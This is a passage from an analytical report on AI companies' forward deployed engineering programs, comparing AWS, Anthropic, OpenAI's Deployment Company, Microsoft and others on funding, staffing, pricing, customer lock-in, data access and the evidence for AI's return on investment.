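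The $14 billion is the investors' $10 billion valuation of the company before the deal plus $4 billion of new money, so their share should be about 29%. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* puts OpenAI's initial contribution at $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion. At the investors' price, $500 million would buy less than 4% of the company, so OpenAI must have received most of its stake for other contributions, such as its name, engineers and knowledge of upcoming models.

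Axios reported that the investors are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped. Neither term was in OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web describes the 17.5% as an annual return over five years, with OpenAI covering any shortfall. These terms make the investors in some ways more like lenders than owners.

The guaranteed 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. With 300 engineers, DeployCo would need to gain about $2.3 million per engineer each year, in profit or company value, to meet the guarantee without OpenAI's help. Analysts cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* expect 2,000 to 4,000 engineers within three years. That would lower the required gain to between $175,000 and $350,000 per engineer, which is much more plausible. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to make DeployCo grow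 quickly.

DeployCo should have no trouble getting introductions. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, compared with the "hundreds" in the network of Ode's investors. Managers at the sponsored businesses may find DeployCo as awkward to turn down as Ode.

The investors include three consultancies, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. Axios suggested that they might learn about OpenAI's plans and share them with clients, or that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement. But all three are among the first consultancies to train engineers at Anthropic's academy, so they may want to be on good terms with whichever AI company their clients choose.

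### Tomoro, Northslope and DeployCo's staff

DeployCo got its first engineers by buying Tomoro, a British consulting and engineering firm with about 150 FDEs and "deployment specialists". Tomoro had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the game developer Supercell. The deal has presumably closed. It still needed regulators' approval in May, but Slaughter and May, a law firm that advised OpenAI on it, now says the staff have joined.

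A second purchase followed in July. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that Northslope, a firm founded by people from Palantir, would bring DeployCo's total to "hundreds" of FDEs. OpenAI did not disclose the price. OpenAI is also lending DeployCo some of its in-house engineers, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a late-July *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI does not appear to have published a more exact headcount since then. Even if "hundreds" means 900, that would be less than half of the analysts' lower estimate.

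Orosz doubted whether FDEs at separate companies such as DeployCo would still influence the product. Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, was OpenAI's first FDE. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*, he says FDEs tell OpenAI's researchers where a model is weak, for example at understanding documents, and the researchers then acquire data to improve it. FDEs also report which tools are missing. The need to coordinate several agents led OpenAI to publish Swarm, a free software project that later became its toolkit for building agents. Fournier says OpenAI does not train models on customers' data unless a customer explicitly asks.

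This is better evidence of a link to the product than AWS or Ode has offered. But Swarm came from OpenAI's in-house team, while most of DeployCo's engineers came from firms that OpenAI bought. These engineers may find it harder to get a researcher's attention than Fournier did.

### BBVA and the other customers

In late July, more than two months after its launch, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to favor companies that had long worked with OpenAI. OpenAI's best-documented engagement is therefore the work of its in-house team.

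The customer, BBVA, wanted to automate writing credit documents, which its staff did about once a year for each borrower. Fournier says OpenAI suggested a system that assesses credit risk continuously, so the bank could see within days how a war or a blocked shipping route affected its loans. BBVA's team had already spent months on a credit risk tool. An OpenAI engineer showed them another way to build it, in which some agents check the work of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

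The share of wrong answers fell by at least half. This result is more informative than most because BBVA's earlier attempt gives at least a rough idea of what the bank could do without the engineer. The accounts of the NFL and Smarsh don't include a comparison like this.

However, Fournier also says that the BBVA system improved sharply as OpenAI moved from GPT-5.0 to GPT-5.5, so the bank might have gained some of the 20 points without the engineer, by waiting for a better model. The published accounts do not define an accurate answer. At 80% accuracy, an analyst would still have to find the one answer in five that is wrong. BBVA has also invested in DeployCo, so it has a reason to praise the work.

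Fournier's other example is the farm equipment maker John Deere, where AI helps farmers use fewer chemicals, though he gave no figure for the reduction. He also said that much of what customers were putting into production had begun six to twelve months earlier. If DeployCo's projects take as long, many of those it started in the summer would not be finished by December.

OpenAI's in-house teams have one to five engineers and stay for months or years, depending on how far the project goes. A small team that stays for a year has time to learn a bank's systems properly, but it can serve far fewer customers than an AWS pod on a 45-day cycle. DeployCo has not published a standard length for its engagements.

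DeployCo's engineers also take part in OpenAI's Enterprise Frontier Program, which pairs them with the group that runs AI projects inside a large company. OpenAI gives examples from life sciences, banking and communications, including one about call centers, but does not name the customers.

DeployCo will probably build with OpenAI's models, since OpenAI mentions connecting only its own models to the customer's data and tools when it describes an engagement. It is unclear whether a customer could ask for a competitor's models.

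### OpenAI's partners

OpenAI is also spending $150 million on a network of partners that includes Accenture, Bain and Boston Consulting Group. In the *Journal* report that 赵 summarizes, Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says AI developers are strong technically but lack access to boards and senior executives. OpenAI replied that it regularly talks to boards about their plans for AI. Even if it does, a consultancy that has advised a company for 20 years probably finds it easier to persuade the company's departments to change how they work.

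IBM joined this effort in August. Greiner (2026) reported in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* that IBM's consulting business would include FDEs trained by OpenAI. Anthropic chose a much similar arrangement for its academy two months later. When asked how DeployCo and the consultancies would divide the work, Fournier said that consultancies struggle to keep up with the technology and that OpenAI's engineers help them do so, which left the division unclear.

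### Microsoft's Frontier Company

Microsoft announced its Frontier Company, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 people, on 2 July, two days after AWS introduced its unit. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, called it the "largest, most capable" organization of its kind in the industry (Fortune, 2026).

Despite its name, the Frontier Company is part of Microsoft. It has its own president, Rodrigo Kede Lima, and is responsible for its own financial results. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft for its customers, reports that the Frontier Company seems to be a makeover of existing groups, including Microsoft's consulting services and cloud solution architect program. It could not tell whether the $2.5 billion was new money.

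The 6,000 people in Microsoft's AI deployment business are not all engineers. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers* (2026) calls them engineers in its headline but "industry and engineering experts" in its text, while Directions on Microsoft describes them as engineers and salespeople. The total may be accurate, but the number who write code at a customer is unknown. It is also unclear how many people Microsoft has added since July.

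The $2.5 billion is modest for 6,000 people, at about $417,000 each. It would cover the median advertised salary for an FDE for about two years and three months. The sum makes most sense if Microsoft was already paying many of them, as AWS was when it folded an older team into its new unit.

American Companies, a business news site, describes two promises to cautious buyers. The first is that a customer's data and internal knowledge will stay under its control and will not be used for training that could help its competitors. The second is that the customer may also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or open-source projects. That promise covers only models, and Microsoft says customers also need a platform to monitor, secure and manage their AI systems. Microsoft sells such a platform.

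Microsoft advertises the service with the words "No pilots. Scale from day one." Microsoft is presumably promising to build for production from the start. Taken literally, the slogan would be poor advice, because the invented home insurer would have to let an agent pay claims before anyone had compared its decisions with an adjuster's.

Microsoft's named customers include the London Stock Exchange Group, where engineers helped put AI into Workspace, its software for financial professionals. Microsoft presented this as an early result on the day it announced the company, so the work must have begun under an earlier name. An executive at Siemens says that Microsoft's engineers helped improve an AI assistant for product design, and that the assistant lets customers make faster, better-informed decisions. Novo Nordisk, which is also sending engineers to Anthropic's academy, gave a conditional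 statement: if the company can test ideas earlier and drop the weak ones sooner, "that changes the economics of pharmaceutical development."

Microsoft also relies on consultancies. CFOtech lists Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC among the firms it already works with on forward deployed engineering.

### Google Cloud and Salesforce

Google Cloud has committed $750 million to its partners, five times what OpenAI is spending on its partner network. Such funds can pay for training, marketing or discounts as well as engineers, so the sum gives little indication of how many people will work inside customer companies. Google Cloud is also hiring its own FDEs. By late June, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) counted it among the companies racing to recruit them. Google does not appear to have published how many it has hired, and the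 job advertisement Orosz examined suggests some will work mostly as consultants.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, has planned a team of 1,000 FDEs. At the median advertised salary, they would cost about $188 million a year. Its engineers should have an easier start than most because customers' sales records are already in Salesforce's software, though connecting an agent to a customer's billing system would be as difficult as usual. CRN's *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI* lists Salesforce among the companies investing in FDEs. It is unclear how many of the 1,000 were at work by December or which customers they had served.

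### The programs side by side

The table uses the latest public figures. "Unknown" means that no reliable figure or statement is available.

| Program | Employer of the engineers | Money committed | Stated headcount | Length of an engagement | Other suppliers' models? | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | AWS, with some from partners | $1 billion | "Thousands" planned | 45 days as standard, up to 90 expected | Yes | Lyft's support issues resolved 87% faster, before the unit existed |
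| Ode with Anthropic | Ode | About $1.5 billion, as reported | About 160 in August | Unknown | Yes, where Claude does not fit | "Bottlenecks" down 70% at Sphera |
| Claude Frontier Academy | Trainees' own employers | $100 million | 10,000 planned by the end of 2027 | 12-week project during training | Unknown, but training projects use Claude | None yet |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | DeployCo | More than $4 billion | "Hundreds" in July | Unknown; months to years for OpenAI's in-house team | Unknown, but OpenAI mentions only its own | BBVA tool's accuracy up from under 60% to 80%, by the in-house team |
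| Microsoft Frontier Company | Microsoft | $2.5 billion, perhaps not all new | 6,000, including people who are not engineers | Unknown | Yes | Customer accounts from before or around the launch; return unknown |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud and partners | $750 million for partners | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Salesforce | Salesforce | Unknown | 1,000 planned | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

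An internal unit seems to be the quickest way to announce a large number of engineers. AWS and Microsoft had existing teams to reorganize, so both could cite thousands of people from the first day. The engineers also stay close to the company's other products. Both companies earn money from the computing that any model needs, so neither depends on a single model. That probably explains why they are relaxed about which model customers choose.

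A separate company starts with fewer engineers than an in-house programme. Ode had about 160 in August and DeployCo had hundreds in July, although the two had more money between them than the AWS and Microsoft programmes combined. But a separate company gives the AI developer outside capital, introductions to thousands of businesses and the ability to buy whole teams. OpenAI kept control of its company but guaranteed the investors' return. Anthropic has a smaller stake in its company, and the known terms of its deal include no such guarantee.

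Training other firms' engineers costs the supplier far less. Anthropic's academy budget is $10,000 per engineer, compared with about $417,000 per person at Microsoft and more than $9 million at Ode. However, the figures cover different things. Ode's money is mostly for future growth, Microsoft's probably covers salaries, and Anthropic's excludes salaries because the trainees' employers pay them.

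Most of the suppliers combine these approaches. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an in-house team, a separate company and trained partners, while AWS adds partners' engineers to its own. The published results are little help in choosing between them, because the best come from in-house teams that predate the new programs, and no two suppliers measured the same thing.

The disadvantage of relying on partners is that they have other suppliers. Capgemini has invested in DeployCo, works with Microsoft's engineers and is sending its own engineers to Anthropic's academy. Anthropic cannot make those engineers recommend Claude, even after teaching them to install it. A customer that has not yet chosen a model may have good reason to hire a partner that works with several suppliers.

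## Who pays, who profits and what the customer risks

AWS can charge less for its engineers than they cost and still make money, because customers keep paying to run the systems after the engineers leave. Every time an agent handles a claim or answers a question, it uses a model, storage and other cloud services. The supplier's income from these services, called usage revenue, can grow much larger than the fee for the engineers.

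Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described the wider effect as a flywheel on an earnings call in October. According to a Chinese account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), he said that companies run AI on AWS because they keep their data and applications there, and that AI then increases their use of ordinary computing, storage and networks.

### When a loss on the engineers pays off

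All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AWS sends a pod to the home insurer for 45 days. Salaries, benefits, travel and the engineers' idle time between customers come to $300,000. AWS charges a fixed fee of $120,000, so it loses $180,000 on the engagement. After paying the model's developer and its own running costs, AWS then keeps 30 cents of every dollar the insurer spends on usage.

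AWS breaks even when its share of the usage equals the loss:

$180,000 ÷ 0.30 = $600,000 of usage

If each of the insurer's 50,000 claims a year uses $2 of models and cloud services, the insurer spends $100,000 a year, AWS keeps $30,000 of it, and the pod takes six years to pay for itself. That is a poor investment, because the insurer may well replace the agent before then. But if the insurer also uses the agent for other kinds of claims and in its call center, and spends $400,000 a year, AWS recovers its loss in 18 months and gains $120,000 in every later year. AWS therefore has a good reason to choose customers with many processes to automate, and to have its engineers stay to automate a second one.

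The calculation overstates the engineers' contribution by crediting them with all of the usage. If the insurer would have built the same agent on AWS a year later without help, the pod added only one year of usage. Even at the higher rate, that year is worth $120,000 to AWS, $60,000 less than the pod cost.

Good engineering also reduces usage revenue, at least at first. The team working on the NFL's fantasy football assistant cut the assistant's costs by 45% with one change, so AWS presumably earned less per question. But if the assistant had been too expensive to run on a busy Sunday, the league might have dropped it, and AWS would then have earned nothing from it.

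The whole unit could pay for itself in the same way. If AWS spent the full $1 billion and collected no fees, it would need about $3.3 billion of extra usage to break even, earning 30 cents on each dollar. Amazon (2026) put AWS's sales at an annual rate of $184 billion in the third quarter, so the extra usage would be less than 2% of one year's sales. Because those sales were growing by 39% a year, the engineers' contribution would be very hard to see in the accounts.

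### What AWS charges

AWS does not appear to have published a price for an engagement. Constellation Research reported that AWS would use fixed prices based on outcomes, but fixed and outcome-based pricing differ. An insurer that agreed to a fixed price of $120,000 for a 45-day project to speed up claims would pay the full amount even if the work took 90 days. Under outcome-based pricing, it would pay less, or nothing, if claims were not processed faster. It is unclear how AWS combines the two, who decides whether a project has succeeded and whether the customer gets money back if it fails.

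*Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026), an article from the research firm Forrester, points out that a supplier paid for outcomes takes on a risk that customers used to bear alone. The customer still bears some of it, because tying the supplier's fee to results does not tie the usage bill to them. An agent that proposes the wrong payment can use as many tokens as one that proposes the right one.

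By April 2026, Anthropic, Salesforce and others had shifted from flat subscriptions to charging by use, while Adobe planned to charge for agents only when they work, according to *Amazon Web Services*, a page that collects The Information's reporting. AWS cites its own market study, in which 80% of the customers interviewed were moving toward outcome-based pricing, though "moving toward" could mean anything from a signed contract to a general preference.

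AWS also pays its partners to increase customers' use. Under Business Value Realization, a program that AWS (2026) added to its partner website in June, AWS automatically pays a consultancy as its customer completes stages of adoption. AI agents write weekly reports that show the consultancy where users drop off. This should help customers who bought a useful tool but didn't train their employees to use it. But employees can use a tool every day without saving their company any money, so adoption alone doesn't show that the customer has gained the business value the program is named for.

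### How one customer's bill reaches both companies

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it another reason to want its customers to use Claude. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2025. In April 2026, it announced another $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more if certain commercial milestones were met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on both companies' filings, puts Amazon's total investment at $18 billion by 30 June, with $15 billion of that $20 billion still available.

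Anthropic also said in April that it would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. EconoTimes reports that the figure in the filing is at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. That averages $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annual sales.

Most of the $110 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or its other investors, because Amazon's $18 billion would cover less than two years of the average spending. Such deals can still look circular, since Amazon gives Anthropic money to spend at Amazon.

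Suppose the insurer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The split is also invented. AWS keeps $10 for making the sale and passes $90 to Anthropic. Anthropic spends $50 of that on computing from AWS, which makes a 40% profit, or $20. AWS gains $30 in total, which could account for the 30 cents on the dollar in the earlier example. Anthropic has $40 left for research, staff and profit.

Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. AWS also earns revenue from the purchase, so adding the two companies' sales together counts some of the insurer's money twice.

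EconoTimes reports that cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue, though it includes sales through Google and Microsoft as well as AWS.

Amazon also gains when Anthropic's value rises. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Investors have since valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If the stake had grown in proportion, it would now be worth about $188 billion, but the real figure is probably lower because Anthropic has issued new shares. Thousands of AI agents like one insurer's claims agent might visibly raise the stake's value, though a single agent does not.

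Amazon's stake gives it little formal control. Its 2026 investments were in nonvoting stock, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of nonvoting shares. Anthropic also does not depend on AWS alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $110 billion for AWS is about 14% of that.

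AWS earns money whichever model a customer uses on Bedrock, but Anthropic earns nothing if AWS's engineers install another company's model, so the two companies' interests are close but not identical. An AWS engineer who recommends Claude may not be neutral, though the recommendation may still be right.

### The data centers behind the engineers

The $1 billion for engineers equals less than half of 1% of Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026. Jassy expected that spending to reach $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Most of it is for AWS, but the total also includes robots and satellites.

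Amazon is spending more cash than it brings in. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, was minus $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon expects its capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027.

AWS is paying engineers to create demand when it can hardly meet the demand it has, which may seem odd. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, that customers were "gobbling it up", and that the company had a $578 billion order backlog. AWS CEO Matt Garman says in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that customers often commit to capacity for three or five years, which reduces the risk of building it.

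Some of those commitments come from AI developers, though, and Anthropic can only keep buying $11 billion of computing a year if businesses keep buying Claude. Embedded engineers help create that demand and spread it over more customers, which would make AWS less exposed if one large developer cut back. Demand from big companies is already rising quickly. 鲍 reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as they had a year earlier. Most of that increase must have come without embedded engineers, because the new unit was only three months old at the end of the quarter.

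### Is AI becoming a services business?

According to the title of Neely's summary of the McKinsey explainer, these engineers "expose the services core of AI". The argument is that a software company can sell the same program to another thousand customers at little extra cost, while a consultancy has to hire more people. If every useful AI system needs a team of engineers, AI companies will grow more slowly than software companies and keep less of each dollar they earn.

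AWS has a high operating margin, but it is so large that services would have to grow enormously to reduce that margin much. In the third quarter, it made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, a margin of just under 39%. If it added $10 billion a year of services and made no profit on them, its margin would fall only to about 37%.

Anthropic's margin has less room to fall. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyzes private companies, estimated Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) at about 44% in the second quarter. It calculated that a margin below 35% would reduce the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. Services that earned no gross profit would lower the margin to 35% if they brought in about a quarter as much revenue as everything else Anthropic sells. Based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that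 Mowshowitz gives, that would be more than $4 billion of services per quarter, enough to pay about 90,000 engineers the median FDE salary. Ode, which Anthropic only partly owns, has about 160 engineers.

The argument is therefore weak as a prediction about either company's profits in the next year or two, but stronger as a warning about growth. If customers cannot install AI without engineers, the number of engineers limits how much usage the suppliers can sell, however profitable the engineers' work is.

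Suppliers reply that the labor is temporary. Vasquez told CIO Dive that the agents are meant to keep running after the engineers leave. Partners can also reuse their software at the next customer.

Forrester agrees that the engagements are temporary but expects the customer's own employees to replace the supplier's engineers. Its example is Uber, which sent 30 of its own engineers to sit with staff in finance, legal and human resources for two weeks at a time. One financial report that used to take two days now takes ten minutes. If Forrester is right, businesses will still need engineers for this work but will employ them directly, so their salaries won't reduce AWS's or Anthropic's margins.

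Palantir's history supports both sides. Its Foundry platform absorbed much of its engineers' custom work, yet the company kept sending engineers to customers, who by then wanted more ambitious things. Something similar is happening to BizCloud Experts, a Texas consultancy that partners with both AWS and Anthropic. BizCloud's president, Sepehr Noorizadeh, describes a customer whose staff were building their own tools with Claude faster than the company could keep up (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Partner BizCloud On Anthropic Claude Push, AI Not Killing Jobs*). BizCloud no longer had to spend weeks collecting requirements, and its job became running the infrastructure and setting the checks that a tool must pass before it goes into production.

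Each system will probably take less labor, but the total depends on how many systems customers want. If each takes half as much work and customers order three times as many, suppliers and partners will need 50% more labor.

### Dependence on one cloud or model

Forrester warns that as a company's data, workflows and rules accumulate on one supplier's platform, "the cost of moving rises". The supplier can then raise prices or improve more slowly than its competitors without losing the customer.

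AWS's main reply is that customers can choose among models. Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, and thinks most companies will use several, sometimes in the same application. John Furrier, an analyst at theCUBE Research, similarly says in *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (Knight, 2026) that interchangeable models let buyers avoid paying for premium ones they don't need. (TheCUBE is a paid media partner of AWS's conference.) Customers can also leave AWS and keep using Claude, which Anthropic sells through Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as well (Anthropic, 2026).

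These replies address dependence on the model better than dependence on the cloud. The insurer could switch its claims agent from Claude to another model on Bedrock and would mainly have to repeat its tests. If it moved the agent to Google Cloud, it could keep Claude but would have to rebuild the permissions, the connections to its claims systems and the tools that search the knowledge graph. A new service, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which AWS began previewing in December, may increase dependence on both companies. It combines Anthropic's software for running agents with AWS's security controls, so a customer gets a working system sooner but has more to replace if it leaves either company.

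Some of this dependence begins before any engineer arrives because, as Bushman noted, customers have usually chosen a cloud and a model by then. Before making those choices, a company that wants to keep its options open should ask what leaving would cost. It should also keep its tests and written business rules in a form that works with other providers.

### Systems the staff cannot maintain

An agent that works in April may fail in November because someone changed a form, a policy or the model. If the only people who understand it have left, the customer must pay for them to return or stop using it. The risk is greater when other agents wrote most of the code, since the customer's engineers may never have had to think through how it works.

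AWS's answer is the gradual handover, with its runbooks and training. Amazon also argues that the knowledge graph keeps expertise in the customer's code rather than in "institutional knowledge that could rotate off". That would be an improvement for the insurer, whose adjusters' habits are currently unwritten, but someone would still have to notice when a written rule is out of date.

AWS has mixed incentives because it charges for usage. It earns nothing from an agent that has stopped working, so it wants agents to keep working. But it has less reason to mind if the customer has to hire another pod to keep the agent running.

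The insurer could test the handover during the pod's last two weeks. An AWS engineer would break the connection to the payment system in a test copy, and the insurer's staff would have to find and repair the fault without help. If they couldn't, the insurer would know before the final payment was due. Forrester suggests a slower test, which is to compare the number of supplier engineers in the building two years from now with the number of the customer's own.

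### Outsiders' access to data

At the insurer, embedded engineers may see bank details and medical information while they build the claims agent. The cloud company stores the data, and the model processes whatever the agent reads. Amazon's general reply is that the finished system runs in the customer's own AWS account, with encryption and hardware that isolates it from other customers, and that data "never leaves the customer's governance framework". This means the customer's rules apply to the pod, but people in the pod may still see claims, so the insurer should use invented or anonymized claims where it can and remove the engineers' access when they leave.

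On 2 December, AWS and Anthropic introduced a way for customers who cannot send data to an outside data center to use Claude on their own premises. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), AWS will install machines in the customer's building that process every prompt and answer there, and the customer will provide the space and power. Amazon says that its operators cannot access what the model is processing, that Anthropic cannot see customers' content, and that neither company trains models on that content. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among those looking to use the service.

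A private AI installation could satisfy a regulator that requires data to stay in a particular country or building. It does little to reduce the customer's dependence on AWS, which still runs the machines, and it doesn't change what embedded engineers can see. A mid-sized insurer may also find it hard to justify one for its burst-pipe claims.

The replies contain less about know-how. An engineer who has learned how one insurer handles storm claims can use that knowledge at the next insurer without copying any files. Chen told Haranas that AWS even expects its partners to take software, including industry ontologies, from one customer to the next. Forrester reports that Tata Consultancy Services will contribute reusable tools for Claude Code under a partnership with Anthropic, starting with tools for claims adjudication and lending.

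When engineers reuse what they learned at one insurer in their work for another, the second insurer gains and the first may lose. Reusing general knowledge, such as what a deductible is, does the first insurer no harm, but reusing its private rule for spotting fraudulent claims could do a good deal of harm. Only a contract that separates general knowledge from private rules will reliably keep those rules out of a competitor's system.

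### Partners' fear of displacement

AWS's partners sell much the same work as its new unit. Channel Dive asked whether AWS was "setting the table for partners or eating their lunch". Vasquez said it was setting the table, and that AWS would then be able to grow with its partners.

Part of the threat to partners is price. In the invented example, AWS could accept $120,000 for work that cost $300,000 because it expected to earn the difference from usage. An independent consultancy with the same costs has no such revenue, apart from any incentives AWS pays it. It would have to charge more than twice as much for the same pod or do the work with far fewer people.

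AWS has responded by offering partners some of the $1 billion and a share of the projects it leads. Rashid told CRN that partners contribute existing relationships, industry knowledge and "operational reach".

Noorizadeh is the most enthusiastic partner to have spoken publicly. In *AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners’* (Haranas, 2026), he says the unit is "not a competitor" and that AWS brings partners into its conversations with customers. He worked at AWS for four years before joining BizCloud in April 2026, and his firm hopes to win business by selling alongside the unit, so he has little reason to criticize it.

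Noorizadeh mainly argues that AWS's engineers will produce prototypes quickly and that "someone's going to have to go deploy it at scale". But AWS promises to take systems into production itself and to leave the customer able to run them. If it does both, it will leave less work for BizCloud than he expects.

For now, a shortage of engineers probably protects AWS's partners more than any promise does. AWS has more than 140,000 partners, and even a unit of 2,000 engineers could complete only one or two thousand engagements a year. Forrester thinks only the largest consultancies can supply thousands of engineers to thousands of customers.

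Small regional firms outside the upper tiers of AWS's partner network face a greater risk than large consultancies. They cannot apply for the FDE Competency, and Channel Dive was unsure whether suppliers would build these programs "with them or around them". If they lose a project to AWS, they may lose a customer they have served for years, while a large consultancy can look for another project.

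## Does the evidence show that AI is worth the cost?

Suppliers mostly publish gains, such as hours saved or support issues resolved faster. A customer deciding whether to continue needs the return on investment (ROI), which is the net gain divided by the full cost. The customer also has to measure that gain against what would have happened without the project.

In an invented example, a supplier reports that its engineers gained a customer $3.0 million in a year for a fee of $0.5 million. The net gain of $2.5 million is a 500% return on the fee. But the customer also spent $0.3 million in staff time and $0.4 million on models and cloud services, and 40% of the gain would have come anyway because some employees had already begun using AI tools on their own.

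| What the calculation includes | Gain | Cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's fee only | $3.0 million | $0.5 million | 500% |
| Plus the customer's staff time | $3.0 million | $0.8 million | 275% |
| Plus models and cloud services | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | 150% |
| Minus the 40% that would have come anyway | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | 50% |

A 50% return in one year is still very good, but it is a tenth of what the supplier reported. The customer can find the two missing costs in its payroll and its cloud bill. It is much harder to check whether 40% of the gain would have come anyway, and if the true share were 60%, the return would be zero.

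The result also depends on how long the system lasts. If it ran for a second year with the same gain, and the only further cost was $0.4 million for models and cloud services, the two-year return would be 125%. That is probably too high, because the longer the period, the more likely the customer would have built something similar itself.

### The 95% figure

People who argue that AI isn't worth its cost most often cite a figure from a 2025 study by the NANDA initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): 95% of companies' generative AI pilots produced no measurable business impact, according to Channel Dive's summary.

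"No measurable impact" is a weaker finding than "no impact". The invented home insurer's first pilot would fall within the 95% even though the agent agreed closely with the adjusters on 180 of the 200 claims, because those claims were already closed and the agent could not have saved any money on them. A pilot on live claims could also fall within the 95% if nobody had recorded what it cost to handle a claim beforehand. Embedded engineers might help the insurer put a promising pilot into production, but they can't make an agent useful if the idea behind it was bad. If an agent is useful but nobody measured its effect, the insurer may only need better financial records.

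AWS reported that more than 65% of its Innovation Center's 2025 projects had reached production. That figure isn't comparable with the 95%, because a system can be live and useful to its users without anyone having measured its effect on the business. The center's workshops and data checks must also have removed many ideas that other companies would have tried and abandoned, so some of its apparent advantage could come from choosing better projects. Helping customers choose projects is a real service, but it costs less than sending a team for 45 days.

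The 95% figure also describes pilots that used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is poor evidence of what a company would achieve with the models of December 2026.

### AWS's 240%

Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of Generative AI Solutions On AWS* (October 2025), which AWS commissioned, gave a far more favorable figure. It put the return at 240% over three years, with the money recovered in under six months. Forrester's consultants interviewed 11 managers at companies ranging from a 10-person marketing firm to a communications company with 100,000 employees. They also surveyed 321 people and spoke to five AWS partners.

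Forrester calculated the 240% for an imaginary company with 3,500 employees and $1 billion in annual revenue, which it created by combining those companies' answers. AI would bring this company $16.5 million in benefits and cost it $4.8 million, after Forrester reduced future sums by 10% a year because later money is worth less.

| Benefit | Value over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
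| New business | $6.1 million | Affected revenue rises by 10% |
| Staff efficiency | $5.7 million | Affected employees save 25% of their time |
| Customer retention | $3.2 million | Half as many customers leave |
| Automated processes | $0.8 million | The company saves 36,000 hours |
| Marketing | $0.7 million | Clicks rise by 65% and purchases per click by 85% |

Forrester was careful in some respects. It counted only 12% of the extra revenue as profit, whereas the Chamberlain forecast is all revenue. It cut its three revenue estimates by a further 10% or 15% for risk. It also valued the 385,000 hours that employees saved at about $18 each before discounting, so it evidently did not value every saved hour at full pay.

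The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Everyone in the sample had experience deploying generative AI on AWS with a partner, so companies that gave up before deployment were left out. Even in this group, only 69% of survey respondents reported increased revenue and 64% reported better efficiency, yet the imaginary company gets both benefits in full.

The 10% rise in revenue comes only from people who could put a number on the effect, and they were probably those with the most to report. For marketing, Forrester wrote that interviewees' campaigns saw "up to" 65% more clicks, and then applied the 65% to every campaign. The best result became the typical one. (Marketing is such a small part of the total that this hardly changes the 240%.)

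The revenue estimates matter much more, because they make up about 61% of the benefits. With only the savings in staff time and automation, the return falls from 240% to about 33%. If 40% of those savings would have come anyway, the company loses about a fifth of what it spent.

That calculation is too harsh on AWS, since some of the extra revenue was surely real. The technology chief of a healthcare company told Forrester that an AI sales assistant had cut the time needed to prepare quotes by more than 90% and raised the share of customers covered by the company's sales staff from 30% to over 90%. The company credited the assistant with tens of millions of dollars in new revenue in less than a year. The sales staff probably could not have tripled their coverage that quickly without AI.

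The healthcare case is good evidence that AI can pay very well, but the 240% figure is weak evidence of what an average company should expect. The study also can't show what the partners' engineers contributed, because every company in it had used a partner. One manufacturer's finance director said its partner developed workflows at least three times faster than "traditional projects", but the manufacturer's own staff might also have been faster with the same AI tools.

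### What companies said in 2026

Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, draws on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. Few of these companies had laid people off because of AI, but they were hiring less. They often got the most value from AI where they had rearranged jobs and whole workplaces to suit it.

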